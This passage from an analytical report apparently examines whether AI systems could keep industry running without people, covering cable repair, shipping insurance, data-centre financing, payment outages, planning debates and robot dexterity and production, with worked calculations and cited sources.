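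Air freight suffered because airlines in the Gulf carry much of the cargo between Asia and Europe. World capacity fell 22 percent on 1 March, when governments closed their airspace, and the combined share of Qatar Airways and Emirates fell from 12 percent to 4, according to Rutair (2026). Over the whole of March, demand fell 54.3 percent for Middle Eastern airlines but only 4.8 percent worldwide, according to the *Air Cargo Market Analysis* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Cargo on passenger aircraft fell 12.1 percent, while cargo on dedicated freighters fell only 0.9 percent, according to PortCalls.

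Airlines moved aircraft onto direct routes between Asia and Europe, where capacity soon rose 29 percent above the previous year's. IATA found that by April, world air cargo demand was 4 percent higher than a year earlier, with freighters carrying much of the growth. Air freight recovered much faster than shipping because aircraft can fly around closed airspace. Flying cargo around the Gulf still cost more, but the added cost matters little for an accelerator.

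### How crews repair an undersea cable

Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of international data traffic, according to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. OpIndia's *What are undersea internet cables and why they are under threat* (2026) reports that more than 570 are in service. A typical long cable contains several pairs of glass fibres inside layers of steel, copper and plastic. The copper carries power to repeaters, which amplify the light about every 60 to 100 kilometres.

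When a cable fails, engineers on shore send a pulse of light down a fibre and time the echo from the break. The distance is

d = c × t / (2 × n)

where c is the speed of light, t is the time until the echo returns, and n is about 1.47, because light travels that much more slowly in glass. An echo after 10 milliseconds means that the break is 300,000 × 0.01 / (2 × 1.47), or about 1,020 kilometres, along the cable. If the copper is touching seawater, engineers can also estimate the distance from the change in voltage. They then look up the position on a chart of the cable's route and send a ship.

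1. The crew loads spare cable and joints that match the damaged system, while the owners obtain permits from the coastal state.
2. At the site, the crew drags a grapnel, a hook on a long line, across the cable. A cable on a deep seabed has too little slack to reach the surface in one piece, so the grapnel usually cuts it.
3. A winch raises one end. Technicians test it, seal it and leave it hanging from a buoy.
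4. The crew raises the other end, cuts off the damaged part and splices on spare cable. Jointers strip back the layers, melt the glass fibres together, reconnect the copper and mould new insulation around the joint. They X-ray the joint to check for flaws.
5. The ship lays the spare cable back to the buoy, where the jointers make the final splice.
6. After another test, the crew lowers the cable to the seabed. In shallow water, a remotely controlled vehicle may bury it.

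Storms and missing parts can interrupt cable repairs. After a volcanic eruption cut off Tonga in 2022, full restoration took almost 18 months, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* in War on the Rocks. Most of that time was spent confirming the replacement cable's specifications, making the cable in France and shipping it.

### Are 22 repair ships enough?

War on the Rocks reports 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year and about 22 suitable repair ships. Fishing and anchoring cause more than 80 percent of faults, according to the ITU. If there are 180 faults a year and each occupies a ship for 20 days (an illustrative figure), repairs take 3,600 ship-days, enough to keep 3,600 / 365 = 9.9 ships busy all year.

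Twenty-two ships therefore look like plenty, but faults come in clusters and ships are spread around the world. If a region has one ship, and faults happen at random and vary widely in difficulty, the average wait before a repair starts is

W = u / (1 − u) × R

where u is the share of the time that the ship is busy and R is the average repair time. With 9 faults a year and 20-day repairs, the ship is busy 49 percent of the time, and the average wait is 19 days. With 14 faults, it is busy 77 percent of the time and the wait rises to 66 days. A region can have long delays even though its ship is idle for part of the year, and borrowing a ship from another region leaves that region with less cover.

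Response times for cable faults have more than doubled since 2012, according to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem*, written by a network operator's chief executive. Mauldin, in *Market Forecast*, says that six ships have passed 40 years of service, the normal limit for a purpose-built cable ship, and that about 64 percent of maintenance ships will reach the end of their service lives by 2040. He expects 48 percent more cable by then. If faults rose in proportion, an illustrative repair workload of about 10 ships would grow to nearly 15. TeleGeography's *It's Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships* (2025) estimates that the industry needs 15 replacement ships and 5 additional ones, at an average of $150 million each.

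### Several cables at once

In early 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen struck the cargo ship Rubymar in the Red Sea, and its anchor dragged across three cables. War on the Rocks reports that full repairs took about six months. The work was dangerous, and Yemen's rival authorities disagreed about who could grant permits. Tony O'Sullivan, who runs the network operator RETN, says in Capacity Media's *Ship likely cut subsea cables in the Red Sea* that the cuts disrupted up to 70 percent of data flow between Europe and Asia. RETN sells overland routes that compete with these cables, so he has a commercial interest in a high figure. "Disrupted" also includes traffic that operators slowed or moved to other cables, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of the data was lost.

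In September 2025 another anchor apparently damaged at least four cables in the same sea. Connections slowed in India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, and Microsoft moved some of its cloud traffic to longer routes. Recovery took longer in Vietnam, which lost five of its international cables in February 2023 and regained full service only nine months later. Spare capacity can usually cover one fault, as it did when operators rerouted traffic around a broken cable off Pakistan in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Pakistan undersea cable failure causes internet outage near Strait of Hormuz*). After several faults it may run out, and the repairs have to be done one after another.

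War can also keep ships from sailing, which new ships would not solve. In early March 2026, unions and employers gave seafarers the right to refuse to sail in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, and ship owners hesitated to send crews even when they could get insurance.

### A data centre without its network

A data centre cut off from the wider network can keep calculating. A training run can continue if its data, software and spare servers are already on site. Staff in the building can use the models, and so can nearby customers if a local line still works. But the data centre can't answer queries from elsewhere, receive new data or take part in a training run spread over several sites. Remote operators may also lose access, and some software stops when it can't check a licence or password with a distant server.

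A slow backup link can restore some of these functions. Suppose a satellite link carries 100 megabits a second and a chatbot's answer takes 3 kilobytes, or 24,000 bits. The link can carry about 4,000 answers a second, enough for many users. Copying a model with two trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take 3.7 days over the same link, but about five minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second fibre link. A cable cut would therefore disrupt transfers of models and training data much more than text.

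### Trucks, ports and ships without people

Driverless trucks are in commercial service on a few routes. The American company Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back behind the wheel at the truck maker's request. Motorways in dry, sunny places suit these trucks best. Driverless trucks account for a tiny share of road freight, and most still hand over to human drivers or yard staff at each end of the trip.

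Ports have gone further with automation. At the most automated container terminals, such as Yangshan in Shanghai, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, and operators supervise the cranes from an office. The International Transport Forum counted about 50 automated terminals in 2021, with roughly 4 percent of the world's container terminal capacity. Most automate the yard more fully than the quay, where wind and waves move the ship.

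Crewless ships are at an earlier stage. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes autonomous vessels as only starting to move beyond concepts. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland was designed to sail without a crew, but entered service in 2022 with people on board. Its short coastal route and electric motors make it relatively easy to run without a crew. On an ocean crossing, engineers clean filters, fix leaks and sometimes replace engine parts. A ship without them would need machinery that runs for weeks without maintenance, or enough backup machinery to reach port after a breakdown.

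Much of the remaining work happens when a vehicle stops. Dockworkers fasten containers to the deck with steel rods, and mooring crews catch heavy ropes and loop them over bollards. A few ports hold ships with vacuum pads instead, which would be practical for an unattended port if every berth had them. A driverless truck with a burst tyre can pull over, but a mechanic has to drive out and change the wheel beside moving traffic.

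Repairing undersea cables combines several of these difficulties. A machine already aligns the fibres and melts them together, but jointers prepare the ends, rebuild the layers around them and judge whether the joint will survive for decades on the seabed. A robotic ship would have to do all this on a rolling deck, for many designs of cable, after finding and lifting an end that may lie several kilometres down.

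## Paying for, insuring and coordinating the work

A working ship or factory can stand idle because nobody has insured it or paid for its fuel. Lenders and investors pay for mines, fabs and data centres years before these earn anything. Insurers spread losses, banks settle payments, and firms learn from prices what has become scarce. An industry run entirely by machines could do without debts and dividends, but it would still have to decide which factories get scarce supplies such as helium.

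### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly in chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their plans changed during the year.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
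| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's plan had reached $175 billion in July, but the company cut it because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

Profits no longer cover all of this spending. Free cash flow is what a company has left after running costs and investment. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, and only Microsoft's was still positive. Amazon accounted for $33.5 billion of the shortfall. Asianet Newsable puts Amazon's shortfall at only $7.6 billion, probably because that figure covers twelve months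 instead of three.

The companies are therefore borrowing. Large cloud companies now issue 10 percent of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1 percent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, according to IESE Insight.

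### Following the money at one site

A company can build a data centre without putting all of the debt on its own books, as Meta is doing with its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion joint venture to pay for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns the rest.

1. The funds put in some of their clients' money and raise the rest by selling bonds, often to insurers and pension funds. At other sites, a bank provides a construction loan, which longer-term lenders replace once the building is ready.
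2. The venture pays builders and equipment makers in stages, usually after an engineer has confirmed that each stage is complete.
3. The tenant, in this case Meta, buys the accelerators separately. The chip supplier has to book capacity at TSMC and order memory months before it can deliver them.
4. The tenant uses the computers or sells access to them, and pays rent to the venture.
5. The venture uses the rent to pay interest and repay the bonds.

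Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, but investors need much longer to recover their money. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the campus's value in case it leaves. Without that guarantee, lenders would have to judge whether anyone else would want a huge data centre in rural Louisiana.

### How much a loan costs

If a borrower repays a loan in equal yearly instalments, each payment is

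A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. Suppose, for illustration, that a site costs $40 billion and the owner borrows all of it for five years. At 8 percent interest, the yearly payment is $10.0 billion. At 12 percent it is $11.1 billion.

Suppose rent brings in $12 billion a year and the owner's running costs are $1.5 billion. The remaining $10.5 billion covers the payment at 8 percent but not at 12 percent, so the higher rate would bankrupt the owner even though every computer works. The lenders would probably keep the site open, since closing it would cost them $10.5 billion a year, but nobody would build a second one on those terms.

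How long the equipment lasts matters even more than the interest rate. The large cloud companies' accounts imply that their property and equipment last about seven years on average, but advanced chips could become obsolete within two, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026). At 8 percent interest, repaying $40 billion takes $7.7 billion a year over seven years, or $22.4 billion a year over two. A real site's annual payments would fall between these figures because its buildings and transformers outlast its chips.

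Delays are expensive too. If the owner has borrowed the full amount and then waits a year for a transformer, the interest at 8 percent is $3.2 billion.

The companies in the table can borrow for much less than 8 percent. Meta's 30-year bonds paid about one percentage point more than US government debt. Smaller AI companies pay more, and rates are rising for everyone. The US government was paying 5.22 percent on ten-year debt in mid-October 2026, up from 4.24 percent six months earlier, according to Global News' *IMF warns about major economic risks* (2026).

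### If lenders lose confidence

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist at the time said that AI companies relied mainly on equity, not debt, so a crash need not spread through the financial system. A year later the IMF was much more worried. So was the Bank of England, which in July had pointed to AI companies' growing bond sales (Realtid's *IMF*).

One concern is circular financing, in which a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI developer that promises to buy chips or computing from it. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. If a developer can't keep its promise, the investor loses part of its investment and some expected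 sales at the same time, and the debt behind the deal loses value.

The IMF also sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than companies expected, or bring smaller gains. Its stress test found that banks overall would cope with a severe shock, but banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets, up from 18 percent a year earlier, would end up with less capital than regulators require.

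A crash would hardly affect the computers already running, because they would still earn more than their electricity and staff cost. It would mainly slow expansion and, later, the replacement of old computers. After the telecoms crash of 2001, many owners of new optical fibre went bankrupt, but other companies bought the cables cheaply and used them for years. Chips would lose their value much faster than the cables did. Turbine makers and chip toolmakers might also cancel new factories and lay off skilled workers, and they would need years to undo that if demand returned.

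### When a payment system fails

Banks in the euro area settle large payments with one another through T2, a system run by the European Central Bank and national central banks. T2 and a related system for securities handle more than €3 trillion a day. On 27 February 2025 the securities system stopped shortly after 8 a.m., and T2 stopped two hours later.

Technicians first blamed the database, which delayed the switch to backup systems. Bug.hr's *Pad platnog sustava ESB-a* reports that managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments at 11:30, but staff had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen got through. It was afternoon before the ECB traced the fault to a piece of hardware at one of the system's four sites. Staff finished moving the work to backup systems at 17:15, and settlement resumed at 18:00. An ECB official said the backup should have taken over automatically.

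Wages and pensions arrived late in several countries, and more than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, waited for benefits. Clearstream, which settles about 500,000 securities trades a day, also reported delays, according to BusinessLIVE's *ECB’s multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). The same software update made T2 fail again on 29 June and 6 July 2026, according to The Paypers' *ECB's T2 payment system hit by second outage* (2026). The second failure lasted about 40 minutes.

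The harm reported from the 2025 outage fell on households, banks and brokers, not factories. Industry can withstand a short outage because most suppliers give their customers 30 or 60 days to pay. This credit is a buffer, like a stock of spare parts, but it depends on suppliers trusting that they will be paid. The economist Alistair Milne said that if the outage had lasted into Friday, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that hadn't arrived.

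Some sellers won't release goods until a bank confirms payment. Suppose a power station has five days of fuel left and its next cargo is sold on these terms. If payments stop for a week, the power station shuts down for two days, even though nothing physical has broken and a loaded ship is waiting outside the harbour. Energy traders face a similar problem with margin calls, which are demands for extra security that they often have to meet within a day. A trader who misses one can lose the contracts that a power station was relying on for fuel.

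In a survey of 25 central banks by the think tank OMFIF and the security company Giesecke+Devrient, more than 70 percent thought a 24-hour failure of key payment systems would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Only two expected offline payments to be widely available, according to UA.News' *More than 70% of central banks concerned about payment system disruptions*. Payment systems also run in data centres, so a long power cut could stop both the computers and payments to the people who repair them.

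### Insuring ships in the Gulf

Ordinary ship insurance usually excludes war. Owners buy separate war-risk cover, normally for a year, and pay extra for voyages through dangerous waters. After the Iran war began, some insurers sent cancellation notices and then offered the cover again on new terms.

Before the war, the extra premium for a voyage through the Strait of Hormuz was about 0.25 percent of the ship's value. It had risen to about 3 percent by early March, according to The Business Times' *Maritime insurance premiums surge as Iran conflict widens*. It fell when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, then rose to between 3 and 10 percent in July, according to The National's *War risk shipping premium surges again as tensions escalate* (2026). For a $100 million tanker, the extra premium was $3–10 million in July, compared with $250,000 before the war.

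Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent. About 1,000 ships, together worth more than $25 billion, were in and around the Gulf when the war began. If each had a separate 1 percent chance of being lost, insurers could expect to lose about 10 and would rarely lose more than 16. But a single battle or minefield can hit many ships in the same week. Insurers can then learn little about the next month from past losses, so they charge more or limit how much they cover.

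An uninsured ship often can't trade, even with a willing crew, a full tank and a working engine. Banks that lend against ships require insurance, many ports require proof that the owner can pay for an oil spill, and few cargo owners would risk putting their goods on an uninsured ship.

It is less clear that this happened on a large scale in the Gulf. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents London insurers, says that ships stayed away because of the danger to crews, not a lack of cover (Daily Sabah's *Ship insurers weigh war risks for critical but perilous Gulf route* (2026)). Insurers have an interest in saying so, but the figures for oil support their claim. A large tanker carries about 2 million barrels, so a premium of $3–10 million adds $1.50–5 to a barrel that sells for up to $100. London insurers also received fewer inquiries in July as attacks resumed (gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk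 Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026)), which suggests that many owners had decided against the voyage before asking the price.

For cheap cargo, however, the ship's insurance premium can be a large share of the cargo's value. Suppose a $20 million ship carries 50,000 tonnes of ore worth $100 a tonne. A premium of 3 percent of the ship's value equals 12 percent of the cargo's value, and a premium of 10 percent equals 40 percent. Few buyers would pay that if they could get ore elsewhere.

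The alternative routes became more expensive too. In September the cost of insuring a tanker that loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks, according to *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026). In mid-October a sinking near Hormuz left insurers with another total loss (Sellers, 2026, *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge*).

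To reduce the danger, the United States helped ships through the Strait of Hormuz and announced that it had cleared mines from the main shipping lanes. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, replied that clearing mines was not enough while ships still faced attack, according to Mondaq's *Strait Of Hormuz* (2026). In early July the head of the International Maritime Organization asked governments to press insurers for lower premiums. The insurers' international association objected that premiums reflected real attacks. Iran struck more tankers within days.

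Governments can also insure ships themselves. The United States set up a war-risk insurance bureau in 1914, when private cover became too expensive, and Ukraine helped to fund cheaper cover for ships using its Black Sea ports in 2023. Such schemes can get ships sailing again when the price of insurance is keeping them in port, but they don't reduce the physical danger to the ships.

### Choosing without money

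Without people, nobody would collect debts or receive profits, and insurance would lose most of its purpose. A payout lets an owner order a new ship, but only if a shipyard has the steel, parts and labour to build it. An automated system would have to keep spare ships instead. It would also need something like a payment system to record what was reserved for each factory, so that the same tank of helium wasn't reserved for two of them.

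It would still have to choose between uses for its resources. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a planned economy couldn't do this rationally. For example, a planner might be able to make a cable from either copper, which takes more ore, or aluminium, which takes more electricity to refine. Mises said that without market prices for ore and electricity, the planner has no common unit for comparing them.

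Mathematicians later showed that a planner can calculate such a unit. Suppose a system has 100 units of helium and 80 hours of lithography. A batch of AI chips needs 2 units of helium and 1 hour, and a batch of power chips needs 1 unit and 2 hours. If each batch is worth 3 points, the best plan is 40 batches of AI chips and 20 of power chips, worth 180 points. One more unit of helium would raise the total to 181, so helium has a "shadow price" of 1 point per unit, which the planner can calculate without anyone buying or selling anything.

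The Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed a simpler method in the 1930s. A planning board would announce prices, and factory managers would treat them like market prices. The board would then raise prices for goods in short supply and lower them for goods in surplus. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could solve the equations directly, "in less than a second".

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that the planner would not have the right numbers to put into the equations. Much of the relevant knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is about to fail or which customer could wait a week. In a market, people can act on what they know and respond to a price without knowing what caused it. In the example above, if a batch of AI chips takes 2.5 units of helium instead of 2, the plan needs 120 units and production stops early.

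Prices have limits as a way to allocate scarce inputs. As Akimitsu points out, a government that controls a scarce input may use export licences to exert its power, and then buyers cannot secure a delivery at any price. Prices also reflect how much buyers can pay, which is why fabs got helium in 2026 while a university laboratory had to consider which magnets to give up.

Modern supporters of planning say computers have overcome the old objections. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in 1993 that a computer could plan a whole economy in detail because each product uses only a few of the others directly. With 10 million products and 100 direct inputs each, the planner needs a billion numbers, a modest amount of data today. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski add that huge companies already plan most of their internal operations.

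The usual reply is that many of the numbers don't exist until someone tries to use them. Engineers learn whether a second supplier's transistor works by redesigning the converter and testing it, and they learn a fab's yield by running wafers. In the spring of 2026 nobody knew how much helium fabs could save, because many had never had to try. A large company can also check its plans against outside prices, which a single worldwide system would not have.

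This reply seems right about a planner who collects statistics from a distance. It is weaker against AI systems that run the factories, because they could try things out and report the results at once. Soviet factory managers often hid spare capacity to get easier targets, and copies of a single AI system might have less reason to do so. But a test wafer would still take months, and conditions would keep changing in the meantime. A workable arrangement might look rather like Lange's, with the system in each factory bidding for helium at prices that change as stocks of it rise and fall.

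Someone would also have to decide that a batch of AI chips is worth 3 points. In a market, that figure comes from what customers will pay. In a system without customers, it would depend on the system's goals, and several AI systems with different goals could disagree about who should get the helium, as governments do.

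## Replacing skilled hands and unwritten know-how

However well a system plans its production, a person or machine still has to fit the valves and change the pumps. Today people usually do this work, using manual skill and know-how that may not be written down. The best robots now succeed at many practised tasks more than 90 percent of the time, but they do clearly worse at unfamiliar tasks, which repairs often are. Few humanoid robots exist so far, and they too need people to maintain them.

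### The parts of a repair

Suppose a cooling pump in a data centre starts to leak. A mechanic has to reach it, perhaps by climbing over pipes with a bag of tools, and see where the water is coming from. As she loosens each bolt, she has to feel whether it is turning properly or about to snap. She has to work out why the seal failed, because a new one won't last long on a bent shaft. If a bolt has rusted solid or the spare doesn't quite fit, she has to improvise. Finally, she has to check that the pump holds pressure.

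Robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots already deliver food, inspect underwater pipes and carry goods around warehouses commercially without human control, while most work that involves handling objects is still in the laboratory. Moving around takes less precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. But the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, and wheeled ones, which run for 10 to 20 hours, struggle on rough ground.

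Robot vision works well when the object is in plain view. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that some warehouse robots handle goods with over 99 percent reliability. Working inside a machine is harder. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case, where there is little room and visibility is poor.

The evidence on whether robots can work by touch is mixed. One robot fitted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But both jobs involve a few known connectors, and Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can transfer a skill to new objects unless a test has shown it.

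Diagnosis depends largely on sensors. Software can already find one faulty server among thousands, but it can't analyse the vibration of a pump that has no vibration sensor. Checking a repair is often easier. For example, a pressure gauge can confirm that a seal holds. Improvising is the least developed of these abilities. In furniture assembly, which involves tools and parts of many shapes, the best robot in the survey positioned wooden planks while a person drove the screws.

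A repair fails if any of its six parts fails. If a robot did each part correctly 90 percent of the time, it would complete 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of repairs. If it also noticed every failure and could try again once, each part's success rate would rise to 99 percent and the whole repair's to 94 percent. Better checking can therefore make up for a lot of clumsiness, as long as the mistakes, unlike a snapped bolt, can be reversed.

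### Practised tasks and unfamiliar ones

Much of the recent progress comes from robot foundation models, which developers train on many tasks, often with many kinds of robot. One of the strongest is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report that it often succeeds over 90 percent of the time at tasks from its training data, and that it succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them.

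In one test, the model folded shirts with two industrial arms it had never used for laundry, and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and were also new to the task, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The model changed its grip to suit the larger arms, which is a modest kind of improvising. The operators were working through robot grippers, so the test doesn't compare the model with people using their own hands.

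*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (September 2026) allows a more direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In one task, a robot picked a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. In a second, it picked up a shuttlecock from a table and placed it on another one. The rates for familiar conditions in these two tasks come from subtracting the unfamiliar trials from the total.

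| Test | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, in the company's own tests | often over 90% | 60–80% |
| Carrot, after learning from demonstrations | 96% (24 of 25) | 32% (8 of 25) |
| Carrot, after further trial and error | 100% (25 of 25) | 68% (17 of 25) |
| Shuttlecock, after learning from demonstrations | 70% (21 of 30) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Shuttlecock, after further trial and error | 90% (27 of 30) | 80% (16 of 20) |

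The carrot robot performed almost perfectly until the researchers changed the conditions, and the drop was smaller with the shuttlecock. Many repairs involve fitting parts or driving screws, which neither task required. *LM-X* (2026) reports a task closer to repair work, in which a robot inserted a precision part and aligned two small screw tips to within about a millimetre in 80 percent of attempts. But the developers had trained the robot on that task, and because it made only 20 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 58 to 92 percent.

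Robots can fail even at practised tasks when one model has to do many of them. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes 30 tasks on real robots that test skills such as precise placement and handling soft materials. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a 45 percent success rate on them with one model for each type of robot, against 37 percent for a rival. The developers had trained their models on these tasks. The organisers can't verify which model a participant is running, so the scores depend partly on participants' honesty.

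Tests on tasks that outsiders choose are more convincing but less common. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities set their own tasks and compare pairs of models without knowing which was which. This produces a fair ranking, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is reliable enough for a job. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (July 2026) states that such models still struggle to generalise in ordinary settings, where the camera angle, the table height and the wording of an instruction all vary. A repair robot would face much larger differences between pump rooms.

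### Whether robots need a sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that more of the current training will not make humanoid robots dexterous, because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long and dropped or fumbled several matches, although she could see as well as before.

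Brooks then argues that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record the right information and prepare it for a computer. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were training humanoids mainly on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has some financial interest in the matter, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

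Three months later, Physical Intelligence effectively replied with a demonstration. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, had proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household jobs, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. He had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows a robot with simple two-fingered grippers doing most of the jobs the company tried, usually with less than nine hours of training data per job. The result is more impressive because the company had not chosen the tasks.

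The average success rate was only 52 percent, though, and two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool. Holson had written in IEEE Spectrum that peeling an orange takes forceful and precise fingertips. The results suggest that cameras can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks expected, but that some tasks need better hands.

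Others reply that robots could use different senses. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, mentioned the argument that self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with lidar and radar, so a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks answered that he objected only to trying to learn from ordinary cameras alone, not to such sensors. Another reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands, and that nobody without touch can find the right object in a bag without looking.

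That last example is close to a mechanic's work, because a mechanic's hand often blocks the view inside a machine. Brooks's argument seems strongest for such jobs and weakest where the robot can see what it is doing. Lee suggests redesigning machines with bigger knobs so that clumsy hands can operate them. This would work for new equipment, such as the cable-free server racks that some companies are developing, but not for the pumps and chip tools already in use.

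### How many robots factories could make

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, another Epoch AI study (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the trend may not last. Robotic arms are a more mature product. Manufacturers made about 570,000 in 2025, and output doubles only about every eight years.

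The study examines how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand and money almost unlimited. The scarcest component would be the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, and world production of 2 million a year gives the same limit. The actual limit is lower because other machines need reducers too.

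That humanoid has fairly simple hands. Tesla's latest has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if the industry followed its example, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Suppliers may not be able to make enough of the tiny ones used in fingers, so for a while manufacturers might have to choose between making more robots and making more dexterous ones.

Builders in China usually take 10 to 12 months to finish a new factory, though they can do it in 6 to 9. Most Western countries need two years or more, but converting a Western car plant takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, the industry would need about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, 40,000 people to build it and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run it.

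Denain and Rivière combine these limits into estimates of the yearly production rate at the end of 2030.

| Judgement | Humanoids | Four-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million | 2–5 million |
| Plausible | 5–10 million | 8–15 million |
| Near the upper limit | over 15 million | 20 million |

The estimates assume that demand surges at the end of 2027, that much of 2028 goes into building capacity, and that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories. They exclude robots building more robots. A separate comparison with wartime production of tanks, aircraft and other goods gives a higher range for humanoids, 10 to 30 million a year, but doesn't consider whether there would be enough parts. The study assumes the sudden leap in ability rather than forecasting it. Given the success rates on unfamiliar tasks, a leap by the end of 2027 seems early, and a later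 one would push all these dates back.

### Robots that look after robots

If people were gone, some of the robots would have to spend their time maintaining and replacing the others. The net labour that one robot contributes each year is

N = h − u − b / L

where h is the hours it works in a year, u is the hours of upkeep it needs, b is the hours of work it takes to build a replacement, and L is its life in years. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot works 6,000 hours a year, needs 600 hours of upkeep, takes 2,000 hours to build and lasts three years. Then N is 6,000 − 600 − 667, or about 4,700 hours, so nearly four fifths of its working time is available for other jobs.

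If the same robot lasts only one month, building its replacements takes 24,000 hours a year. With upkeep, the fleet would need about four times as much labour as it could supply, so it would soon shrink to nothing. To break even, each robot must last 2,000 / 5,400 of a year, or about four and a half months.

The result also depends on how fast robots work. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people on the tasks surveyed. If 600 and 2,000 are the hours that people would need, and robots take three times as long, the net gain falls to 2,200 hours. If they take five times as long, there is a net loss of about 330 hours. The building time should also include the labour that goes into the parts, starting with mining. If that brought the total to 20,000 hours, a robot that worked at human speed and lasted three years would still take more labour than it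 supplied.

Easy repairs can make up for parts that wear out quickly. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If another robot could replace the motor on site in 10 hours, including the labour to make a new one, weekly replacements would add 520 hours a year, compared with 104,000 hours for rebuilding the whole robot every week.

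For now, people do this upkeep. Ai and colleagues end their paper by thanking the technicians who maintained and repaired the robots.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

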